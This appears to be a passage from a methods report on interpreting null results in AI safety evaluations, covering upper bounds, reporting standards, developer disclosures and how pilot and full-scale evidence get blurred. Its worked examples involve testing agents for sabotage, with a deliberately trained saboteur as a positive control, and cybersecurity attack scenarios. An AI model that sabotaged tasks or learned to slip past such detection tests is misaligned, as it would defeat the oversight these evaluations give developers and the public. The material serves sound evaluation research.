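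The claim should name the danger that the data rule out and the conditions under which they do so. If it concerns one kind of harm, its bound should come from the prompts that test that kind. For a suite of 2,000 prompts split equally among ten kinds of harm, a null result gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent for the whole suite but only 1.5 percent for each kind. Kaur recommends a separate report for each harm category and each model, which would prevent a developer from using the 0.15 percent figure to support a claim about biological weapons.

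### Three reporting standards

STREAM (August 2025) has 28 criteria in six categories. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, and most have a further requirement for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance for human uplift studies.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that automatically gathers and combines existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs, to avoid giving developers another form to fill in. The system flags missing information and traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. This helps with ambiguous results, such as a score "on MATH" that comes from a 500-question version of that benchmark.

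Kaur's template, from July 2026, is the only one of the three designed specifically for null results.

| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Chemical and biological benchmarks | AI benchmarks in general | Red-team null results |
| Sample size | Number of questions; number of runs for full credit | Not guaranteed, since a card can have blank fields | Independent trials, samples per prompt and effective sample size |
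| Uncertainty | Any appropriate measure, such as a confidence interval or standard error | Not guaranteed, for the same reason | Exact 95 percent upper bound, plus one adjusted for clustering |
| Pilot or full-scale | No criterion | In the wider framework, but not a field on the card | No field |

STREAM's uncertainty requirement is too loose for a test with no failures. A developer could report a standard error, which is zero when there are no failures. The word "appropriate" might rule this out, but explicitly requiring an upper bound would be safer. The 28 criteria also don't include a minimum detectable effect or a positive control. The guidance on uplift studies comes closer, telling researchers to be clear about what a study has the power to show, especially when the sample is small.

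Kaur's template includes a prespecified minimum detectable effect and the rate at which the test detects a positive control. It has 22 rows, and some would be difficult to complete. One is for the correlation between related trials, "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but evaluators can't estimate it from a run with no failures. Kaur also says that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. They should have the counts, but any laboratory that hasn't tested a positive control or tried unfamiliar kinds of attack would need to do more runs.

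The template's formula for effective sample size can also give too low a figure. It divides the number of trials by the design effect for repeated responses to a prompt. If each prompt is counted as one trial, the formula corrects for repeated responses that the total never included. With 328 prompts, five responses to each and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the formula then gives 109. The calculation should start from all 1,640 responses, which gives 547.

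None of the three requires evaluators to label a run as pilot or full-scale. A 20-question pilot could meet every criterion in STREAM, because the criteria cover the reporting and not the quality of the evaluation. Ghosh and colleagues list pilots as worth documenting but leave them to linked records such as preregistrations, since published results rarely contain that information. Kaur's template would show that a pilot was small, but not that the team was still changing the test.

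Beyer and colleagues come closer to making the distinction, though their proposal concerns test sets rather than reports. Each new benchmark would come with a small, fixed subset for quick experiments, and researchers would use the full set for their main claims. The documentation would state which claims each set can support. They recognise that people may come to accept results from the small subset as sufficient, and they rely on peer reviewers to prevent this.

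### What developers have reported

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers, dating from 2023 to May 2025 and covering models such as GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Only one rate of harmful output in all nine had an exact numerator and denominator, probably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts in 328. None of the documents gave enough information about how trials depended on each other to interpret the rates. Kaur describes the review as preliminary and plans to publish a fuller one separately.

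In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two of the researchers graded the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They then invited each company's safety team to object.

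| Report | STREAM criteria at least partly met, for a single evaluation |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it omitted the human scores that the other two included. None of the three reports stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. One private test of biological weapons knowledge in the Claude Opus 4 report had only 33 questions, so a score of 50 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 17 points either way.

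The o3 report also shows how an unexplained change to a test can produce a null result. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent when OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When they later used it, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Reed and colleagues think both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not fully explain why the results changed. If the ceiling was the problem, adding more questions of the same kind would only have made the misleading null result more precise.

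These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so other developers probably disclosed less. But the reports all came out before STREAM, and both reviews cover documents more than a year old. The reviews show what developers left out before these standards existed, so we can't tell from them whether developers have improved since.

Ghosh and colleagues provide more recent figures, which cover AI benchmarks in general and not only safety tests. Their system holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of these settings and the outside groups' reports contained 16.6 percent. The system collects its data automatically, so it could count a setting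 as missing when a developer had published it in a place the system doesn't cover.

For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers usually have no second result to compare. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Such a difference could decide whether a model appears to be below a safety threshold.

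### The deliberative-alignment result

In 2024, OpenAI researchers published results for deliberative alignment, a method of training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. They reported that their o1 model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the two public test sets in the paper were large enough to support this claim in a comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to estimate the counts by measuring pixels in a chart.

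| Test | o1 answered correctly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, 313 harmful requests, automated scoring | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human scoring | 92 percent | 90 percent | 0.38 |
| XSTest, 250 harmless requests | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The claim requires an improvement on both tests, but the difference on XSTest was not significant, so the public results alone couldn't support it. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's findings sound, because the researchers also used larger internal test sets. Readers can't examine those sets, so the evidence they can check is weaker than the evidence behind the claim.

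A study profile would have shown the limits of the XSTest result. The difference was 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −1 to +9. With 250 prompts per model and failure rates like these, the test had 80 percent power only for differences of about 7 points or more. Detecting a true difference of 4 points would have taken about 816 prompts per model.

Those calculations treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same prompts. o1 wrongly refused an estimated 18 requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an estimated 28. A paired test would show a clear improvement if all 18 were among the 28, with a p-value of 0.002, but the p-value would be about 0.18 if none were. The chart doesn't show which requests each model refused, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Publishing the result for each prompt could have shown this without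 more testing.

The choice of scorer can also change the result. With the automated scorer, o1 was significantly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at refusing harmful requests. When people scored the answers, most of the difference disappeared, because the automated scorer had underrated Claude more than o1. With 313 prompts, either scorer could give an interval narrow enough to look convincing, but the interval would not account for the scorer's bias.

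### The same finding from 20 runs and from 2,000

Suppose two teams test the same agent on tasks that it could sabotage, one with 20 runs and the other with 2,000. The first team reports, "We observed no sabotage." The second team reports, "We observed no sabotage." With invented but realistic details, their study profiles might look like this:

| Field | 20 runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pilot, to check the tasks and scorer | Full-scale, to test whether the sabotage rate is below 0.2 percent |
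| Model version | Identical to the released version | Identical to the released version |
| Fixed in advance | Tasks only; the team revised the scorer after eight runs and rescored them | Tasks, scorer, number of runs and the 0.2 percent threshold |
| Trial unit | One agent run on one task | One agent run on one task |
| Number of trials | 20 | 2,000 |
| Samples per task | 1 | 1 |
| Event count | 0, with human review of every run | 0, with human review of every run the scorer flagged |
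| Upper bound (95 percent, one-sided) | 13.9 percent | 0.15 percent |
| Minimum detectable effect (80 percent power) | None set in advance; 20 runs could detect 7.7 percent | 0.08 percent |
| Positive control | An agent trained to sabotage; the test caught it in 4 of 5 runs | The same agent; the test caught it in 46 of 50 runs |
| Claim supported | The test can detect sabotage; a rate of 0.2 percent is not excluded | A rate of 0.2 percent is excluded on tasks like these; 0.1 percent is not |

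The pilot's control is also weaker evidence than it looks. It caught the saboteur in four of five runs, but at 95 percent confidence the true detection rate could be as low as 34 percent. If the saboteur is caught in 46 of 50 runs, the lower limit is 83 percent.

A summary table has no room for all eleven fields. The event count, bound, purpose, control and verdict fit on one line:

| Result | One-line profile |
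|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0/20 runs; rate ≤ 13.9% (95%); pilot; control 4/5; 0.2% not excluded |
| No sabotage | 0/2,000 runs; rate ≤ 0.15% (95%); full-scale; control 46/50; 0.2% excluded |

The short version works only if the team accurately reports what it counted as a trial. If the second team had run 100 tasks 20 times each, it would still have 2,000 runs, but counting each task once would give an upper bound of 3 percent. The team should then write "0/2,000 runs on 100 tasks", give the upper bound for each count, and change the verdict to "not excluded" unless it can show that repeated runs of a task were nearly independent.

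In the cybersecurity scenarios described earlier, the UK AI Security Institute found no attacks by Opus 5.5 in 300 runs, three for each of 100 scenarios. In one line, that would be "0/300 runs on 100 scenarios; rate ≤ 1.0% by run, ≤ 3.0% by scenario (95%); control Mythos 5, 60%". The line still needs the run's purpose and a verdict, which depends on the attack rate that someone considers unacceptable.

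## Keeping pilot and full-scale evidence separate

Labeling results "pilot" and "full-scale" helps only if the team has kept pilot data, and choices based on pilot data, out of the full-scale result. The team can mix them in several ways, most of which make a null result look stronger than it is.

### How pilot and full-scale evidence become blurred

The simplest way to mix pilot and full-scale evidence is to add the pilot runs to the final count. Suppose a team gets 100 clean pilot runs, then 200 more clean runs, and reports no failures in 300, for an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. If the team would have revised the test and started again after a pilot failure, the pilot could only add clean runs to the total. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time should have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. But if the team keeps restarting until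 it gets a clean pilot, the agent has to get through only the last 200 runs, and its chance of passing rises to 13 percent.

A team can also tune a test on some data and then report the same data as the test's result. Suppose it tries five wordings of a task, with 20 runs each, on an agent that fails 10 percent of the time whatever the wording. Each wording has a 12 percent chance of producing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 48 percent. If the team chooses a wording that produced no failures and reports those 20 runs, it roughly quadruples the chance of a false null result. Running the chosen wording another 20 times and reporting only the new runs would bring the chance back to 12 percent.

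Models change between runs too. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, for example, had very different attack rates in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, and a pooled rate would describe neither version. A pilot on an early version can show that the test works, but its runs don't belong in the count for the released version.

Selective scaling is harder to notice because every published number can be correct. Suppose a team pilots tests for ten dangerous behaviours, with ten runs each, and scales up only those in which it sees the behaviour. If the agent shows each behaviour 5 percent of the time, the team will see nothing in about six of the ten pilots. It can truthfully say it followed up every danger that appeared, even though it tested most of the behaviours only ten times each. In the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness described earlier, the two pilots with the smallest gaps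 were the only two that stayed at pilot size.

Researchers looking for a treatment that works have good reason to scale up their promising pilots. In safety work, a pilot that finds the behaviour it tests for has already shown that the behaviour can occur, while a null pilot leaves the question open. A larger run is therefore often more necessary after a null pilot than after a positive one.

Qualifiers can also disappear as a result moves from an appendix to an abstract and then to a press summary, as happened to the wider of the two intervals from the Active Site trial. Sometimes the word "pilot" stays but means little. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* describes reports that call a study a pilot because it was small or took place at a single centre, with no clear intention of running a main study.

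### What medical researchers ask of a pilot

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) extended it to pilot and feasibility trials. They developed the extension's 26 items through a two-round expert survey, which received 93 replies in the first round, and a two-day meeting.

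The title should identify the study as a pilot or feasibility trial, so that readers know this before they see the result. The aims should concern feasibility, such as how many people agree to take part or whether staff can deliver the treatment. Researchers should explain how they chose the number of participants to suit those aims. For example, a pilot that aims to estimate a rate should ideally have enough participants to give the desired precision. The conclusions should state what the pilot implies for the main trial, including any changes to the plan.

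Eldridge and colleagues advise against using a pilot to test whether a treatment works, because a pilot is usually too small to detect an effect. They recommend that researchers normally report differences between groups with a 95 percent confidence interval and no p-value. In one of their examples, 75 percent of people who received an individual lifestyle assessment had started to change their habits after three months, compared with 68 percent of the others. The odds ratio was 1.38, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.52. The wide interval shows that the pilot settled very little, whereas "no significant difference" might have sounded like a finding. They make an exception for tests of early or substitute outcomes, such as blood oxygen in place of survival, if the pilot has enough power.

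The checklist also includes any criteria researchers set beforehand for deciding whether to proceed. Britain's National Institute for Health Research expects such criteria in applications for pilot funding. Eldridge and colleagues warn against making them too rigid, because a small pilot can miss a threshold by chance. Suppose a safety team will proceed only if its test catches a known saboteur in at least four of five runs. A test that catches the saboteur in 80 percent of runs on average would miss this threshold 26 percent of the time. Many medical researchers now use a traffic-light system, in which a middle range of results means the main trial may be feasible with changes.

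They also recommend reporting the dates of a pilot, since treatments and definitions of disease may change before the main trial. Reporting the exact model version serves the same purpose in an AI evaluation. Wilder and Zhou propose a similar arrangement for machine learning. Researchers who label a deployment as a pilot don't have to meet the demands of a full evaluation, but they should limit their main claims to feasibility, the obstacles they found and their plans for the next version.

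The medical rule discourages conclusions about effectiveness, but AI safety teams need to adapt it so that they still report failures. The CONSORT extension keeps the standard item on reporting all important harms, and in a safety evaluation the harm is often the outcome itself. If an agent sabotages one of 20 pilot tasks, the team should publish that, however imprecise the estimated rate.

### When a team can pool its pilot with the main run

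A team can legitimately pool pilot and full-scale data in a planned internal pilot, where the pilot is the first stage of the main trial. The team fixes the whole design in advance, runs the first stage, uses it to correct the sample size, and then analyses all the data together. The CONSORT extension does not directly apply to internal pilots.

In a comparison of two groups, the team can make this correction from the overall success rate without seeing which group anyone was in. The overall rate contains almost no information about the difference between the groups, so using it has little effect on the error rate of the final test. The Active Site trial's planners greatly overestimated how many people would finish, and they might have caught the mistake this way if they had enrolled people in stages. Their plan implied about 12 completions among the first 40 participants, but at the rate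 the trial eventually found, there would have been about two.

Pooling isn't legitimate if the team changes the prompts, scorer or model version after the first stage, because the early and later runs no longer measure the same thing. A team also shouldn't decide to pool after seeing that the pilot went well, since it would probably have left out a pilot that went badly.

An internal pilot is harder to arrange when evaluators count failures in a single group, because the overall failure rate is the result they want to test. If they look at that rate before choosing how many more runs to do, they need a sequential test like the one described earlier. They can still use the early runs to correct their estimates of cost and running time.

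Leaving out a small pilot usually discards little evidence. With 20 clean pilot runs and 300 clean full-scale runs, excluding the pilot raises the upper bound only from 0.93 to 0.99 percent.

### What to carry over from a pilot

A pilot is most useful for finding faults in the study. Eldridge and colleagues describe a pilot that compared faster surgery with standard care. After randomising 11 patients, the researchers noticed that those assigned to standard care were also getting early operations, because everyone had received fast medical clearance before randomisation. They switched to randomising patients before clearance, so the next trial could compare groups that actually received different care. But a small pilot can easily miss rare faults.

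Researchers can also use pilots to estimate cost and how much outcomes vary. With 20 people in each of two groups, an estimate of variance is typically off by about 23 percent, and so is the sample size calculated from it. Eldridge and colleagues cite advice to include 10 people per group if the main trial will look for a large effect, rising to 75 if it will look for a very small one.

The pilot's observed effect is a much worse basis for planning. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations for Study Proposals* (2006), by Helena Kraemer and colleagues, warns against using it. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, which would take about 98 people per group to detect with 80 percent power. A pilot with 20 per group has a standard error of about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the time its estimate will be between 0.08 and 0.72. Over that range, the power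 formula gives sample sizes from 31 to more than 2,200 per group.

A main study with 31 people per group would have only 35 percent power to detect the true effect. It would most likely produce a null result, which would look like full-scale evidence backed by a proper power calculation. The pilot's estimate also has a 10 percent chance of falling below zero, which might lead the team to abandon the study. Planning around the smallest effect that would matter avoids both problems.

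Even a good pilot estimate can give the wrong sample size for the full study if the formula used to convert it doesn't suit the test. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, studied tests of whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. They first measured how well a score separated questions the model had seen from questions it hadn't, and the result largely held up on new data. But the standard formula for converting this measurement into a sample size failed in all nine cases that had passed their validity checks, because it relies on an approximation that is unreliable for small samples. Simulating the actual test gave sample sizes that were large enough, though cautious.

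Pilots can also mislead a team about how to divide its runs between two groups. The comparison is most precise when the runs are divided in proportion to the standard deviation of each group's outcomes, but a team that estimates these from a small pilot can get them wrong. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, shows that if all the pilot outcomes in one group are identical, its estimated variance is zero and this rule gives it no runs in the main study.

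In a safety evaluation, this would mean no further runs for a model that had no failures in the pilot, so a misleading null result could easily go unchecked. In simulations based on four field experiments, following a pilot of 30 observations this way gave an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine designs. The practice is rare, however, and Yamin found that only 24 of 10,905 trials in an economics registry reported it.

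No plan that uses pilot results to set the split can be better than an even split for every population. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, an even split is the best choice, so any plan that might move away from it does worse on average. Yamin proposes a rule that stays near an even split until the pilot provides strong enough evidence against it. An even split is usually good enough for comparing failure rates. If one model fails 1 percent of the time and another 4 percent, an even split requires only about 11 percent more runs than the ideal split.

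### Untouched data, unfinished studies and fixed gates

Several studies from 2026 show how to keep the stages apart. Shihab and colleagues divide their data into three parts: one for building the score, one for calibrating it and planning the sample size, and one for the final test. They make all their choices about the score before opening the third part, so they can't tune the score on the data that test it.

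*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) was published before its planned study was finished. The plan called for 60 trials in which an AI agent infers a physical law from data, half with familiar laws and half with altered ones, to test whether the agent relies on what it already knows. Only 22 trials had results, two with familiar laws and 20 with altered ones. The law the agent inferred predicted new data in both familiar trials and in eight of the altered ones.

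Chauhan gives these counts but withholds the planned statistical comparison, and states in the abstract that the study does not yet establish the main effect. Withholding the comparison was right, because with ten successes among 22 trials, chance alone would put both familiar trials among the successes about 19 percent of the time. Chauhan allowed reruns after an infrastructure failure but never because of a wrong answer. The scoring software was less separate from the data, since Chauhan repaired it after seeing valid answers that it couldn't read, then used it to rescore completed trials.

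Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, use their pilot only to describe what happened. They study audits that change a patient's demographic description and count how often an AI agent's clinical decision changes. The agent sometimes changes its decision even when the description stays the same. When they ran 16 invented cases ten times each, two identical runs disagreed 8.7 percent of the time. Their pilot ran each case only once per description, so it couldn't separate a demographic effect from variation between identical runs on any individual case.

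A change rate no higher than the background is not evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that if the description shifts the probability of a decision by 10 percentage points, the expected change rate rises by only 1 point, for example from 8.7 to 9.7 percent. Distinguishing those rates would take about 10,300 independent comparisons at each rate. They recommend a paired test that uses the direction of each change, which can be much more sensitive when the changes tend to go in the same direction.

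With four cases, even that test can neither detect an effect at the usual standard nor rule out a large one. If the decision changed in the same direction in all four, the two-sided p-value would be 0.125. If it never changed, the upper bound on the change rate would be 53 percent.

Before the large runs in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fixed gates, which are requirements that data must meet for the analysis to continue. The study looked at the toxicity of model outputs and at the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme outputs become rarer as toxicity increases. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, more than the 0.10 that Zhou had chosen as the smallest difference to report.

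This result failed the sample-size gate because only 100 outputs per condition were extreme enough to use, and the minimum was 500. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou's formula gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the pilot, so chance could easily have produced the original difference. The assumed curve had passed a check of its fit to the pilot data, which shows that a good fit doesn't make up for a small sample.

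The larger run also revealed a problem with the measurement. Toxicity scores could not go above 1, and one model's outputs clustered near that limit. The assumed curve did not fit the results for three of the four models. When Zhou transformed the scores to remove the limit and looked further into the tail, the index for the model used in the pilot fell from about 0.9 to about zero.

A study that stops at a preliminary check can be mistaken for a null result. Zhou concludes that the tail index adds no information beyond average toxicity and the size of the tail. But both main analyses stopped before comparing the models' indices, so they show only that the data could not support a claim of a difference. Even if they had reached that comparison, the decision rule would have detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46 percent of the time.

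### Guidelines for trials with people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) includes many of these practices in its 33 guidelines for trials that compare people with and without access to AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should state in the abstract whether a trial is a proof of concept or a later phase, and whether it is exploratory, tests for a difference, or tests for equivalence. They should register the plan and report any departures from it. Before the trial begins, they should also set the data-quality thresholds at which they would pause or stop it.

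The guidelines recommend testing the full procedure on people outside the main study's sample, then reporting all the pilot's findings and the changes they led to. Using separate participants prevents improper pooling of pilot and main-study data, and keeps people who have practised the tasks out of the main trial. Read strictly, the recommendation would also rule out internal pilots, which seems unnecessary when only the sample size changes.

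The guidelines set the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This guards against false discoveries but makes null results more common. A trial with 80 percent power at the usual threshold would have only about 50 percent at the stricter one, and would need about 70 percent more participants to get back to 80 percent.

The guidelines tell researchers to plan for the stricter threshold, and suggest assuming an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better benchmark. For a simple comparison of averages, that means about 170 to 300 people per group, compared with about 77 in the Active Site trial. A team that adopted the stricter threshold without recruiting more people would be more likely to miss a real danger. The guidelines also suggest equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect, which suits safety claims better.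 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves studies.

### Rules and their cost before a release

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Time it adds before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before the pilot whether its runs will count, and exclude them if anything except the sample size changes | Clean pilot runs strengthen the final result improperly | The time to replace the excluded runs |
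| Fix the prompts, scorer and analysis after the pilot, then collect new data | The team reports tuned data as a test | Some hours to write the plan, plus the new run |
| Count only runs of the version the developer will release | Results from different models become mixed | A new full-scale run after each relevant update |
| Choose which null pilots to scale up by how serious the danger is | Small null results stand unchecked | About 300 clean runs per danger to exclude a 1 percent rate |
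| Set the sample size from the smallest effect that would matter | A lucky pilot leads to a main study that is too small | Often a much longer main run |
| Report a study that stops at a gate as unfinished | Readers take it for a null result | None, unless the team repairs and repeats the study |
| Give the scale and interval in the same sentence as the finding, including in the press summary | Qualifiers disappear | Minutes |

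For automated evaluations, most of the added time is computing time. If an agent run takes an hour and a team can do 50 at once, 300 runs take six hours and 3,000 take two and a half days. Trials with people are much slower. Participants in the Active Site trial worked for eight weeks, so repeating such a trial after every model update would be impractical.

The rule about versions is hardest to follow when a developer keeps changing a model until shortly before release. The developer can freeze the model before the full-scale run, or state that the run tested an earlier version and list what has changed since. If there is no time for a full-scale run, the team should label the published results as a pilot and mark the danger "not excluded". The developer then has to justify the release with other evidence or postpone it.
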